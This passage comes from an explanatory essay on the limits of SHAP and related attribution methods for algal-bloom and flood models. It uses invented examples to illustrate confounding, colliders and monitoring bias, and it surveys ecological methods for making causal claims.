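Martin and Haufe propose a modified attribution called *causal context Shapley*, or cc-Shapley. It keeps the weights of the ordinary Shapley formula but treats the inputs that are already known as if somebody had set them from outside:

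ordinary: E[ Y | x_j, x_S ] − E[ Y | x_S ]

cc-Shapley: E[ Y | x_j, do(x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(x_S) ]

Here x_j is the input that receives the credit, and x_S is the other inputs already known. Y is the real outcome, such as diabetes, not a particular model's output.

If someone could set a patient's glucose to 135 directly, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing about breakfast would then reveal nothing about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. Glucose keeps its attribution, including the extra accuracy gained from knowing what the patient ate. In the BMI example, the cc-Shapley values for BMI have the expected positive sign.

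Martin and Haufe also simulated 3,000 random linear systems. When one input acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it often changed another input's apparent importance considerably, but setting its value did not. In laboratory data on eight proteins, the cc-Shapley values of two proteins matched their simple associations with the target better than their ordinary Shapley values did. This result is encouraging but is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the correct importance of those proteins.

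The method needs the correct causal graph, which Martin and Haufe say often requires expert knowledge, and it assumes there are no hidden confounders. In its exact form, it needs separate models for every input and every combination of the other inputs, which would mean more than 100,000 models for the 14 inputs in the Trieste data. Its values may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so a chart that shows them as shares of a forecast would be misleading.

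Even with a perfect graph, cc-Shapley does not reliably show what an authority should change, because it sets the other inputs from outside but only observes the input that receives the credit. In the diabetes example, glucose gets a high value although it does not cause the disease. In the invented lake, particulate carbon would still get +0.45 and nutrients only +0.20. For the chain from rain to toxin, cc-Shapley gives the same values as the conditional method, because setting the algal count blocks the influence of rain just as observing it does.

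Haufe also co-wrote the two other papers on suppressors cited above, so this criticism comes largely from one group of researchers. But readers can check the arithmetic in the sensor and breakfast examples for themselves.

### A possible explanation for September

Marzidovšek and colleagues called September's negative contribution to the Trieste forecast a bias, but a small invented example shows that even a perfectly trained model could produce the same sign.

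Suppose half of all cases come from September. Half of all cases also have a hidden condition, U, which is equally common in September and in other months. U might be a bloom that has already lasted for weeks. It would keep the algal count high, and the mussels would already have accumulated toxin from it. September and U are each enough to cause a high count. The risk of toxic mussels is:

risk = 0.1 + 0.3 × U + 0.3 × (high count)

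U and a high count equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. The forecasting model receives the month and the count but has no record of U. With enough data, it would learn these risks:

| | Low count | High count | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Never occurs | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Other months | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Risk is higher in September than in the other months overall (0.55 against 0.40), but lower among cases with a high count (0.55 against 0.70). Outside September, only U can produce a high count, so every case with a high count has U. In September, the count is high with or without U, and U is present only half the time. Like breakfast in the diabetes example, September explains the high reading without the more dangerous cause.

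The count in this model is both a mediator, because September raises the risk by raising the count, and a collider, because September and U both affect it. When the model receives a high count as input, the forecast already includes September's harmful effect, so September adds only evidence that U may be absent.

The average risk is 0.475. For a September case with a high count, the SHAP values of September are:

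conditional: ½ (0.55 − 0.475) + ½ (0.55 − 0.60) = +0.0125

marginal: ½ (0.4375 − 0.475) + ½ (0.55 − 0.625) = −0.056

The first bracket in each line adds September when nothing else is known, and the second adds it when the high count is already known. The conditional value is slightly positive because September's higher overall risk just outweighs its lower risk among high-count cases.

The marginal value is negative because its calculation includes a combination that never occurs in the records, September with a low count. This combination has a weight of one quarter in the 0.4375 figure because a quarter of all cases have low counts. The forecast for it depends on how the model extrapolates, and the calculation above assumes 0.10, the same as for low counts in other months.

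A decision tree that splits on the count first would make this prediction, because it groups all low-count cases together. A tree that splits on the month first would group all September cases together and predict 0.55, so the marginal value of September would be zero. A random forest can contain both kinds of tree, and if they were equally common, the marginal value would be about −0.028. The size of this attribution therefore depends partly on the arbitrary choice of which input each tree splits on first, even though all the trees fit the real records equally well.

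In every version, the complete forecast for this case is 0.55, which is above average and correct. With the 0.10 assumption, the high count adds 0.131 and September subtracts 0.056. Similarly, in the published explanation, high algal counts raise the forecast and September lowers it. If something like this happened in the Trieste forest, September's negative value was not a bias in the forecast. It would still be dangerous to read that value as a sign that September is a safe month and reduce testing.

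cc-Shapley would give September a positive value of +0.0375, but only because the invented example reveals U. An analyst who drew the graph with just the month, the count and toxicity would calculate zero. In a real bay, the analyst may not know that U exists, so the method could fail in exactly the situation where it is needed.

### Other explanations for September

The invented model is only one possible explanation. Nobody has shown that a hidden condition like U exists in the Gulf of Trieste, and the real forest had 12 more inputs. At least three other explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

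One is the small number of positive tests in September. The forest probably trained on only about 22 of the 31. A different random split could change which September cases it trained on, and perhaps also the sign of September's SHAP value. Marzidovšek and colleagues explained only one forest. Calculating this value for the same sample in many retrained forests would show whether the negative sign is stable.

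Resampling could also have changed the month's apparent effect. Real records contain whole-number months, but SMOTE can create an artificial toxic case with a month of 8.6. If the software kept these fractions, every training case with a fractional month was toxic. The trees could then have separated the artificial cases from the real September ones, which would have looked safer by comparison. Deleting the "conflicting" negatives would instead have made September look more dangerous if many of those safe cases came from that month.

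Finally, the explanation may depend on impossible combinations of inputs. If the software used marginal values, it would have combined September with conditions from other times of year, such as the 6 °C water the programme once recorded in February. The forest had no September cases like that to learn from, so its forecasts for them could be almost anything. The low-count September cases in the invented model are a simple version of this problem.

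Analysts could test some of these ideas because the data and code are public. They could retrain the forest without artificial cases, or compare marginal and conditional values for the same sample. To test the hidden-condition explanation, they could check whether toxic mussels followed high-count samples less often in September than in other months.

That comparison might be inconclusive, because a high total count in June may consist of different species from a high total count in September. *D. fortii*, the forest's most important input, peaks in autumn, whereas *D. sacculus* and *D. caudata* are more typical of early summer. Comparing only high counts of *D. fortii* would avoid this problem but could leave very few samples from outside the autumn.

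## Monitoring effort, location and correlated inputs

To compare September with other months, an analyst also needs to know how often the programme tested mussels in each month, and why. Over the 28 years of the Trieste record, one calendar month in winter had about 20 toxin tests in total, and one in autumn had about 170. Marzidovšek and colleagues explain that the programme often adapted its mussel testing to the algal counts and, in the first decades, tested less in winter. Since 2011 it has followed a fixed schedule, with more tests from April to November, when the risk is higher.

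### Counts, rates and the decision to test

If 10% of mussels were toxic in every month, 20 tests would give about 2 positives and 170 tests would give about 17. A chart of positives per month would show an autumn peak caused entirely by extra testing. Positives divided by tests would be the same all year.

No month had more than about 170 tests, so September's 31 positives were at least 18% of its tests, compared with 12% for the whole record. September therefore had an above-average rate of positives as well as an above-average count, so a low rate cannot explain why the month lowered the Trieste forecast.

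Each row of the Trieste data is one test, so the forest learns the rate of toxic results rather than the number. Having few tests in a month mainly makes that month's rate unreliable. If the true risk were 10%, 20 winter tests would find no toxic mussels about 12% of the time.

Selective testing is a bigger problem. Suppose the mussels are toxic after 30% of water samples with a high algal count and 5% of those with a low count, whatever the season. Staff test the mussels after every autumn sample, but in winter they test only after a high count.

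| | Autumn month | Winter month |
|---|---|---|
| Water samples | 170 | 200 |
| Samples with a high count | 85 | 20 |
| Mussel tests | 170 | 20 |
| Expected positives | 30 | 6 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 17.5% | 30% |
| Real risk | 17.5% | 7.5% |

Autumn looks five times as dangerous as winter by count, but winter looks almost twice as dangerous as autumn by rate, even though its real risk is less than half as high. The decision to test is a collider because both the season and the algal count affect it, and a dataset that contains only tests holds that decision fixed. In this example, every tested winter sample has a high algal count.

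A model that receives only the month would learn the misleading rates and give winter a positive SHAP value. A model that also receives the algal count could learn that the risk depends on the count alone, and the month's marginal SHAP value would then fall to zero. The Trieste forest receives the counts, which should limit the problem. However, the counts can correct only for tests that staff ran because of the counts. Staff might also test after a reported illness or a closure across the border, and neither is among the 14 inputs.

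The change of laboratory method could also have affected the attributions. A much smaller share of results was positive after the switch from mice to chemical tests, and the sea warmed over the same decades. If the new method accounts for part of that drop, a forest could learn to associate warm water with a lower chance of a positive test. Neither the year nor the laboratory method is an input, so any input that changed over the decades can act as a proxy for them.

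### More monitoring, more recorded blooms

Monitoring also makes it harder to tell whether harmful blooms are becoming more common worldwide. Mongabay's *Climate change isn't fueling algal blooms the way we think, study shows* (2021) covers research by Hallegraeff and colleagues, who attribute the apparent global increase to intensified monitoring and emerging impacts. Enevoldsen, one of the researchers, told Mongabay that some harmful blooms are natural events that people encounter because they now use so much of the coast.

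According to a summary by the European Sustainable Phosphorus Platform, the number of recorded harmful blooms rose in step with aquaculture, probably largely because monitoring intensified. Data on nutrient pollution were inadequate to establish how much aquaculture itself contributes to blooms.

A hypothetical coast has ten harmful blooms every year. People record two of them before any mussel farms open, and eight once growers start testing the water every week. A model trained on these records would rank farming as a strong predictor of blooms. Farming does cause the extra records, so even a sound causal analysis of *recorded* blooms would mislead decision-makers about actual blooms. Closing the farms would bring the recorded total back down to two a year without preventing any blooms.

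Closer monitoring may not explain all of the reported increase. *Coastal phytoplankton blooms expand and intensify in the 21st century* reports a real expansion, and *Algal-dromes* (2026), a paper on illness from algal toxins, names climate change and nutrient pollution as likely causes alongside closer monitoring. These findings may be compatible with those of Hallegraeff and colleagues, because the coastal study covers accumulations of algae in general, many of which are harmless. Conversely, *Dinophysis* can make mussels toxic at densities too low to look like a bloom.

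### Location as a label

Location can improve a forecast without affecting the outcome, much as the month can. In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) trained random forests to estimate the size of extreme winter floods in 134 UK catchments, areas of land that each drain to a given point on a river. They chose catchments with little human interference. With only latitude and longitude as inputs, the national model explained 66% of the variation in flood size (R² = 0.66).

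Coordinates identify the catchment but do not cause floods. The researchers trained the model on floods up to 2010 and tested it on later floods in the same catchments. A model could therefore do well just by learning how large floods usually are in each catchment.

Even with better inputs, differences between floods in a single catchment were harder to explain. In the south-west, the final regional model had an R² of 0.82 across all floods, but individual catchments ranged from −0.94 to 0.69. A negative value means the predictions were worse than using the average of that catchment's test floods every time.

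An invented example shows how a location label can inflate another input's importance. Ten bays have 100 mussel tests each. Unmeasured local currents make the risk of toxicity 30% in five bays and 5% in the others. The records also include the elevation of each bay's nearest weather station, which is different for every bay and has no effect on mussels.

A random forest can use station height to identify each bay and learn its risk. A random split puts the same ten bays in both the training and test data. Shuffling the heights raises the average squared error on the test data from 0.129 to 0.160, so station height appears to matter. In ten new bays, the error would be about 0.160 with or without shuffling. Predicting the average risk everywhere would give a lower error, 0.144.

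The 1,000 tests contain only ten different station heights. Among ten bays, two unrelated, normally distributed variables will have a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction about one time in seven, and collecting more samples from the same bays would not reduce that chance.

Rainfall, geology and land use often vary gradually across a map, so neighbouring sites tend to have similar values of all three, and often similar outcomes. An input can then gain importance because it indicates the region. Ecologists call this problem *spatial confounding*.

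In *Interpreting random forests and navigating illusions of importance in spatial data*, Dumelle (2026) compared random forests that account for this dependence between nearby sites with ones that ignore it, using simulated data and records from 1,061 North American river catchments. Accounting for the dependence could improve predictions, and it shifted importance towards variables with "more meaningful relationships to the response". The simulations are better evidence for that shift because their designer knows which variables matter, whereas someone has to judge what is meaningful for the real rivers. The conference abstract supports the direction of the bias but gives no effect sizes.

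Correcting for location can also hide a real cause. If rock type affects a river and varies smoothly across the map, a location term may absorb the rock's effect. Subtracting the seasonal average can likewise hide the effect of temperature when temperature is a real driver.

### One input, different islands

*Spatial Non-Stationarity in Harmful Algal Bloom Drivers* (Dorado Guerra, Gimeno Monforte and colleagues, 2026) uses 348 observations from 32 sites in the Balearic Islands to study *Gambierdiscus*, a genus of seabed algae whose toxins reach people mainly through fish. Its machine-learning models had an R² of 0.75 to 0.85 on the training data, but only 0.30 to 0.40 in a leave-one-out test meant to measure performance at new locations. A statistical model that separated environmental relationships from differences between sites did somewhat better, at 0.47.

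The researchers also trained separate forest models for different islands. The SHAP importance of temperature ranged from 0.05 to 0.64, and that of phosphate from 0.10 to 0.26. They concluded that temperature's effect depends on location and that phosphate is the only "universal driver".

However, temperature could have the same effect on every island and still vary in importance. Suppose each extra degree raises a forecast by 2 percentage points everywhere. If the temperature is typically 1 degree from its average on one island and 5 degrees on another, its typical SHAP value will be 2 points on the first and 10 on the second. Chance may also have contributed to the differences, since the full dataset has only about 11 observations per site and each island's forest was trained on only part of that dataset.

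Phosphate's steadier importance suggests that the forests used it on every island, but the importance of a good proxy for some other condition could be just as steady.

### Rankings that change with the setup

In EGU's *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on the European Geosciences Union's blog, Ford recalls that the most "important" inputs changed when she altered the model setup, the inputs, the spatial scale or the interpretation method. Ford and colleagues therefore added inputs to their flood models in stages:

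1. Latitude and longitude
2. The large-scale weather pattern on the day of the flood
3. The weather patterns on the three previous days
4. Catchment characteristics, such as size and aridity
5. Rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation on the day
6. Rainfall over the previous days

The final version left out the coordinates, the weather patterns and other strongly correlated inputs. Training all seven versions for the whole UK and for eight regions gave 63 models.

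The national model's R² rose from 0.66 with coordinates alone to 0.84 with all the inputs, and the final version still reached 0.83. The coordinates were therefore very useful on their own but added little once the model had the weather and catchment data.

In the final national model, aridity had the highest SHAP importance, followed by rainfall on the day and before it. Rainfall also ranked high in several regions, but in others catchment size, elevation or the share of river flow from groundwater and other slow sources ranked higher. Different processes may well cause floods in different regions, but the researchers also removed overlapping inputs separately for each region, so the final models did not all have the same inputs available. Aridity probably also varies less within a region than across the UK, which would reduce its regional importance even if it had the same effect everywhere.

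Comparing the models' accuracy does not show which ranking to believe, because the national model did better in 54.9% of catchments and the regional models did better in the other 45.1%. In central and eastern England, the final regional model had an R² of only 0.33, possibly because it lacked information about groundwater. Its ranking is therefore very unlikely to be a good guide to what causes floods there.

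Weather patterns added little to most of the models, yet one low-pressure pattern was present on 19% of UK flood days. All the records describe floods, so the models could learn what makes one flood larger than another but not why floods occur on some days and not others. Judging whether the pattern makes floods more likely would also require knowing how often it occurs on all winter days. An official who saw weather patterns ranked near the bottom of a chart could wrongly conclude that they have little to do with flooding.

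In small datasets, even pure noise can rank well. Yan and colleagues trained a model on a small simulated dataset with extra inputs unrelated to the outcome. The model performed well on its training data and worse on new data, and some of the noise inputs received "non-negligible importance". SHAP described the model correctly, because the model had learned to use the noise.

The risk of a chance correlation is easy to underestimate when there are many inputs. With 40 cases, an unrelated input has about a 5% chance of correlating with the outcome beyond ±0.31. With ten unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one correlates that strongly is about 40%.

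Yan and colleagues recommend comparing importances between training and test data and checking whether they stay stable when the model is retrained on resampled data. An analyst can also add a column of random numbers and distrust any input that does not clearly rank above it. These checks can expose noise, but a proxy such as the month would easily pass them.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows all the correct attributions for real floods or blooms. Mamalakis (2021) therefore developed a *synthetic benchmark*, in which researchers write the formula that produces the outcome and check whether attribution methods recover each input's contribution. The inputs are simulated sea-surface temperatures at 460 ocean points, with correlations copied from real records. The outcome is the sum of the points' contributions, each calculated from that point's temperature using its own curve. With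 a million simulated cases, a neural network explained more than 99% of the variation in the outcome, and the best attribution methods closely matched the true contributions.

Researchers later extended the benchmark to test the effect of correlation. They used nine levels of correlation and four sample sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million cases, and for each combination trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. Stronger correlations did not reduce the average match between attributions and true contributions, and at first improved it. But with smaller samples, they made the results much more variable, so some networks gave good explanations and others poor ones. With a million cases, the match was nearly perfect at every level of correlation.

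Two salinity sensors that always show the same value illustrate why equally accurate models can have different explanations. One model might use only the first sensor, another only the second, and a third might use both equally. On a day when low salinity raises the forecast by 0.20, the marginal SHAP values would be:

| Model | First sensor | Second sensor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first sensor | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
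| Uses the second sensor | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uses both equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The individual values depend on an arbitrary choice made during training, but their sum does not. Similarly, combining neighbouring points on the ocean map into blocks of four brought the attributions much closer to the true contributions. Adding the SHAP values of the four points worked as well as calculating one value for the block. This suggests that SHAP described each network fairly accurately and that the networks had learned different patterns.

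Grouping inputs does not always work this well. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* found that explanations of FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog, depended heavily on how the analysts grouped the inputs. Relying on a single grouping gave misleading explanations, so the paper recommends comparing several.

The ocean benchmark is good evidence that attributions can recover a known formula despite strong correlations. But all 460 inputs contributed to the outcome, no causes were hidden, and no input was an effect of the outcome. The benchmark therefore tested whether the methods could measure the contributions of real causes, not whether they could tell causes from other predictors. It also used a simple sum and far more data than most monitoring programmes collect. By comparison, the Trieste forest trained on about 600 real cases before resampling,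 though it had only 14 inputs.

In the benchmark, networks that agreed with one another also tended to match the true formula. Analysts can therefore retrain a model several times and compare the explanations. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust them, but agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In the earlier example where season made warm water look dangerous, the explanations of all well-trained models that received only the temperature would wrongly attribute the danger to it.

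Some rankings of real data also put known causes near the top. The Trieste forest ranked the toxin-producing *D. fortii* first. Rainfall ranked high in the UK flood models, and heavier rain usually raised the predicted flood size, as expected. These successes make the models more credible. However, researchers recognised these causes from other evidence, and a known cause at the top of a chart does not show that the less familiar inputs below it are also causes.

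### Accurate river models with the wrong response

A model can forecast well even when it uses a real cause in the wrong way. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined neural networks that simulate river flow from the weather. They chose 672 North American catchments where the networks were accurate and traced how the simulated flow responded to a brief, isolated change in one input.

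In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature was associated with more river flow, even when no rain fell. Warmth can melt snow, but where there is little snow it should mostly increase evaporation and leave less water for the river. In snowy catchments, the networks often used potential evaporation (how much water would evaporate if enough were available) as a proxy for snowmelt. Both tend to be high on warm, sunny days, although evaporation itself removes water.

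Bayati and colleagues suggest several possible causes of these errors, including seasonal confounding, missing inputs and training one network on many kinds of catchment. Such a network might learn from snowy catchments that warmth brings more water, then apply the same pattern where there is no snow to melt. The researchers have not shown which of these causes is responsible.

A bar chart of feature importances would not reveal the mistake. Temperature would rank as influential, and a hydrologist who knows that temperature affects rivers might find this reassuring. The error could do harm if an authority used the model to plan for a warmer climate, because the model might predict extra water that never arrives. Other networks have the opposite error. In a simulated warming test, a national river model predicted unrealistically large water losses of about 25%.

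Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, argues that developers test river models almost entirely on how closely they reproduce measured flows, which can hide such problems. He proposes estimating how the real river and the model each respond to rain, then comparing the two. This could catch a model that responds too quickly to rain, or too weakly when the ground is wet. But the estimate for the real river also comes from observational records, so a confounder that distorts those records could make both estimates wrong in the same way.

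## What would justify a causal claim

A confounder in the monitoring records can bias a model, its explanation and the tests of both. Researchers therefore need more than a model that fits the records to claim that an input causes blooms. Ecologists disagree about what else is needed and how much a predictive model can contribute.

### The dispute over predictive models

Ecologists often fit several models to the same data and choose between them with Akaike's information criterion (AIC):

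AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. Analysts choose the model with the lowest AIC, so they keep an extra input only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty for a larger k. Addicott, Fenichel and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an improved understanding of causation in the ecological sciences*, object that such criteria select models for reproducing outcomes, which is a different aim from representing causal effects accurately. Other ecologists made the same objection that year in a review, *Ecology needs a causal overhaul*, which has a section headed "Never Use Model Selection (such as AIC) for Causal Inference".

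An invented lake shows how the problem arises. Each unit of nutrients adds one unit of algae, and each unit of algae makes the water one unit cloudier. Both algae and cloudiness also vary randomly, with a variance of 1. With 100 samples, an analyst who compares two models of the algae would typically find:

| Inputs | Estimated effect of one unit of nutrients | Unexplained variance | AIC compared with the nutrients-only model |
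|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Nutrients and cloudiness | 0.5 | 0.5 | −67 |

The model with both inputs has a far better AIC, but it halves the estimated effect of nutrients. Algae cause cloudiness, so cloudiness predicts algae well, and the model attributes part of the nutrients' effect to it. With 1,000 samples, the difference in AIC would grow to about 691, but the estimate would stay at 0.5. The model would still be a good choice for estimating today's algae from a cheap optical sensor.

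Nichols and Cooch (2025) argue in *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference* that comparing a model's predictions with observations is a key step in testing any scientific hypothesis, including a causal one. They say researchers should start with a specific causal hypothesis, work out what it predicts and then check those predictions. They also prefer to model effects on the rates that change a population, such as survival, rather than on its size alone. For algae, that would mean studying growth and losses as well as cell counts, since a high count can come from fast growth or from a current that carried the cells in.

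They agree with their critics that models relating one outcome to many inputs, without any causal hypothesis, are mainly useful for generating hypotheses. The Trieste forest is one of these models, so on either side's argument its ranking can be used to generate ideas about causes but is not evidence for them.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a successful prediction proves, which depends on what the rival hypotheses predict. Suppose a researcher thinks that river water makes mussels toxic by layering the bay. This hypothesis predicts more toxic mussels after high flow, but so does the rival hypothesis that flow and toxicity both follow the season. A better test is to look at weeks when strong wind mixes the water. If layering is responsible, high flow should make little difference in those weeks, whereas the seasonal hypothesis gives no reason to expect this. A causal graph helps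 the researcher find such a test by showing what each hypothesis implies, so the two camps probably disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

A researcher also can't learn from a predictive model which variables to hold fixed. *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that this is true even of a model that perfectly predicts every variable from all the others. Its example is a study of heart disease and perfluoroalkyl compounds, a group of industrial chemicals. The researchers adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight. If the chemicals harm the heart by raising cholesterol, adjusting for cholesterol hides some of the harm.

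Much of this argument concerns observational records, and the ecologist Lizzie worries that people are forgetting about experiments. In *The Desperation of Causal Inference in Ecology*, a blog post from September 2025, Lizzie recalls asking a student whether causal inference involved experiments at all. The student said no, then confirmed it. Lizzie has no great objection to the statistical methods themselves, only to presenting them as "saviors". The worry about experiments is fair in the student's case but less so for Byrnes and Dee, whose paper Lizzie criticises, since they list randomized experiments first among the ways to deal with confounders and turn to other designs because ecologists can't run experiments at every scale.

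### Choosing what to hold fixed

Byrnes and Dee suggest drawing a causal graph before analyzing the data and, if possible, before collecting it. The graph shows where confounding can enter. A *backdoor path* connects a suspected cause X to an outcome Y, starting with an arrow that points into X and then following arrows in either direction. Such a path can make X and Y associated even if X has no effect on Y.

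A set of variables Z satisfies the *backdoor criterion* if:

- Z contains no effects of X, and
- Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y.

Holding a variable fixed blocks any path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path until an analyst holds it, or one of its effects, fixed. When Z satisfies the criterion, the analyst can calculate P(Y | do(X = x)) with the formula from the first dam example, replacing season with Z.

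Suppose someone wants to know how river flow affects toxic mussels, and that heavy rain both swells the river and makes sewers overflow into the bay. The assumed graph is:

- river flow → salinity → algae → toxin
- rain → river flow
- rain → sewer overflows → algae
- season → rain, river flow and algae
- wind → salinity

| Variable | Hold it fixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Yes | It affects both flow and algae |
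| Rain | Yes | It raises the flow and causes overflows |
| Sewer overflows | No need | Holding rain fixed already blocks this path |
| Wind | Optional | It doesn't affect flow, but including it can make the estimate more precise |
| Salinity | No | It passes on the effect of flow |
| Algal count | No | It passes on the effect of flow |

The graph shows that an analyst with a rain gauge does not need to measure the overflows. The graph also excludes the algal count, which is probably the best predictor of toxicity in the table. An analyst who chose inputs by accuracy would almost certainly keep it.

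All of this assumes that the graph includes every common cause of flow and toxicity. If the dam operator releases extra water during heatwaves, when demand for electricity is high, heat affects both the flow and the algae. The table would leave that path open, and the estimate would be wrong.

*Are predictive models enough?* also describes an older rule of thumb, which is to adjust for variables that are correlated with the suspected cause and are not on the causal pathway. According to the post, this works "really quite well", and although it can fail when a variable is a collider between two unmeasured causes, good real examples of this are remarkably hard to find. The old rule is a reasonable choice for an agency without a specialist in causal graphs.

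*Ecology needs a causal overhaul* also covers *frontdoor adjustment*, which can sometimes work when nobody has measured the confounder. The analyst estimates the effect of flow on salinity, then the effect of salinity on toxin among weeks with the same flow, and combines the two. This requires that flow affect the toxin only through salinity and that nothing confound flow and salinity. A bay would probably fail the second requirement, because summer weather reduces river flow and makes the water saltier through evaporation.

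### Comparing a bay with itself

Byrnes and Dee concentrate on confounders that nobody measured or even thought of. They imagine a survey of marine snails, modelled on the Gulf of Maine. Ocean currents affect both the temperature at each site and the supply of young snails, but the survey recorded only temperature and snail numbers. Comparing warm and cool sites would therefore mix up the effects of temperature and currents. They propose looking at how temperature and snail numbers vary within each site.

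The same idea works for blooms. In this invented record, farm runoff gives the cool bay more algae every year, but nobody has measured it:

| Bay | Year | Water temperature | Algae (cells per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool bay | 1 | 16 °C | 200 |
| Cool bay | 2 | 18 °C | 220 |
| Warm bay | 1 | 20 °C | 100 |
| Warm bay | 2 | 22 °C | 120 |

Within each bay, the count rises by 10 cells per degree, but a straight line fitted to all four rows falls by 18 cells per degree, as if warmth suppressed the algae.

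The algebra is short. Let y be the count in bay i and year j, x the temperature, and u everything about the bay that stays the same:

y_ij = β0 + β1 x_ij + u_i + ε_ij

Subtracting each bay's average from both sides gives:

y_ij − ȳ_i = β1 (x_ij − x̄_i) + (ε_ij − ε̄_i)

The bay's fixed characteristics have disappeared, whether or not anyone knew about them. Economists call this a *fixed effects* design. Giving every bay its own baseline in the regression produces the same β1.

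Ecologists more often use *random effects*, which treat the differences between bays as random draws from a common distribution. This needs less data, but it assumes that those differences are unrelated to temperature, which is false here because the bay with the runoff is also the cool one. Byrnes and Dee think that ecologists often violate this assumption, and their simulations show that doing so biases the estimates.

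Their compromise is to keep the random effects and add each bay's average temperature as another input. In the invented record, the coefficient for temperature is then 10, as it should be, and the coefficient for the bay's average is −35. The −35 combines any effect of being a warm bay with everything else that differs between the bays, so Byrnes and Dee warn against treating it as strong evidence for any hypothesis. It is still a useful diagnostic, because a value near zero would suggest the ordinary random effects model was good enough. If temperature and the bay's average are too closely correlated, the analyst can enter the difference between them instead of the raw temperature.

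Comparing a bay with itself over time controls only for factors that stay constant there. If hot summers also bring more tourists and more sewage, the comparison will attribute the sewage's effects to temperature. Giving each year its own baseline removes anything that affects all the bays equally in that year, but it also removes shared changes in the suspected cause. In the Trieste data, all three bays have the same Soča flow figure on a given day, so giving every sampling date its own baseline would leave no variation in flow to study.

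Lizzie worries that ecologists are adopting these designs too quickly and leaving too little room for uncertainty. In the post, Lizzie singles out and doubts a 2024 estimate that a bat disease raised infant mortality in the eastern United States by about 8%. A within-site comparison can give a precise but wrong answer, though doubting the estimate doesn't refute it.

### Natural and field experiments

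Sometimes an outside event changes a suspected cause in one place and not in another. Suppose a sewage treatment plant opens in one bay, where the share of toxic tests then falls from 20% to 12%. In a neighbouring bay without a new plant, it falls from 18% to 16%. The estimated effect of the plant is the difference between the two changes:

(12 − 20) − (16 − 18) = −6 percentage points

This assumes that the two bays would have changed by the same amount without the plant. An analyst can check whether they changed in parallel in earlier years, though they might still have diverged later for another reason.

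Byrnes and Dee also mention *instrumental variables*, for cases where no available adjustment closes the backdoor paths. An instrument changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, safety inspections at a dam might force the operator to release water on dates set years in advance. If, compared with similar weeks, flow in those weeks is 40 cubic metres per second higher and the share of toxic tests is 4 percentage points higher, the estimated effect is 4 / 40 = 0.1 percentage points per cubic metre per second. The estimate would be wrong if the inspectors also had the reservoir's sediment flushed out, because the sediment could feed the algae.

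Researchers can run a field experiment instead of searching for a lucky event. They could enclose seawater in a dozen large bags in the bay and add nutrients to six of them, chosen at random. Season could not then explain a difference between the two groups. However, a bag may not behave like the bay, since it keeps out currents and may reduce mixing by the wind.

Lizzie's own research shows how much such details can matter. Experiments that warmed plants with infrared heaters or miniature greenhouses found smaller effects on the timing of leaves and flowers than long-term observations did. Lizzie and colleagues collected new data to find out why. The heating had dried the soil, which delays leaves and flowers, and the experiments had also overstated how much they warmed the plants. The experiments had therefore measured the combined effect of warming and drying.

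An experiment with few repetitions can also go wrong by bad luck. A reader's comment under Lizzie's post describes a test of whether more fresh air made health call centre staff more productive. The test lasted about three months and included only two or three full weeks of high ventilation, mostly near the end. Halfway through, the centre introduced a new computer system that slowed everyone down for at least two weeks. Despite a control group, the result was much less informative than the team had expected. A dam operator who tried three test releases in one autumn would have the same problem if currents happened to carry a bloom into the bay.

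### Evidence about the mechanism

Laboratory experiments can test one part of a causal chain at a time. The scallops that accumulated toxin from cultured *D. fortii* are good evidence for the last step in:

river flow → layering → *Dinophysis* → toxin

A causal claim about the dam depends on every step between the river and the toxin. Basic physics explains why fresh water floats on salt water, and instruments lowered through the water could show how strongly the river layers a particular bay. The middle step, from layering to algal growth, is the hardest to establish. Researchers can grow *Dinophysis* at different salinities, but a flask does not reproduce the light, currents and prey of a layered bay. Strong evidence that the algae make the toxin therefore does little to show whether holding back the river would reduce it.

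When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigates causes, it combines different kinds of evidence, accepting all that is relevant, and compares several candidate causes. It calls this approach "causal pluralism". For toxic mussels, the candidates might include *D. fortii*, another species and a change in the laboratory's method. An investigator would ask which of them was present at the right time and place, and which can produce the toxin under controlled conditions. The comparison is worth making because an investigator can suspect the wrong organism, as Marie Kat did with *Prorocentrum*.

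Combining evidence in this way takes judgement, and investigators can give too much weight to evidence that fits the explanation they favour. But when field records, a natural experiment and laboratory work have different weaknesses, a single confounder is unlikely to have produced the same false result in all three.

### Causal Shapley values

Some researchers build causal knowledge into the attribution itself. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the usual Shapley formula but change the value function to:

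v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues used "do" to mean editing the numbers that enter a model, but Heskes and colleagues use it to mean setting the real variables, so the other inputs respond as they would in the world. Calculating that response requires assumptions about which inputs affect which.

The small model from the explanation of SHAP shows why the graph has to come first. It predicted 0.5 for a rainy day with low salinity, against an average of 0.3, and it ignored the rain record. The same model and the same data give different causal Shapley values under different graphs:

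| Assumed relationship | Rain | Low salinity |
|---|---|---|
| Rain lowers the salinity | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| A third variable, such as wind direction, affects both | 0 | 0.20 |

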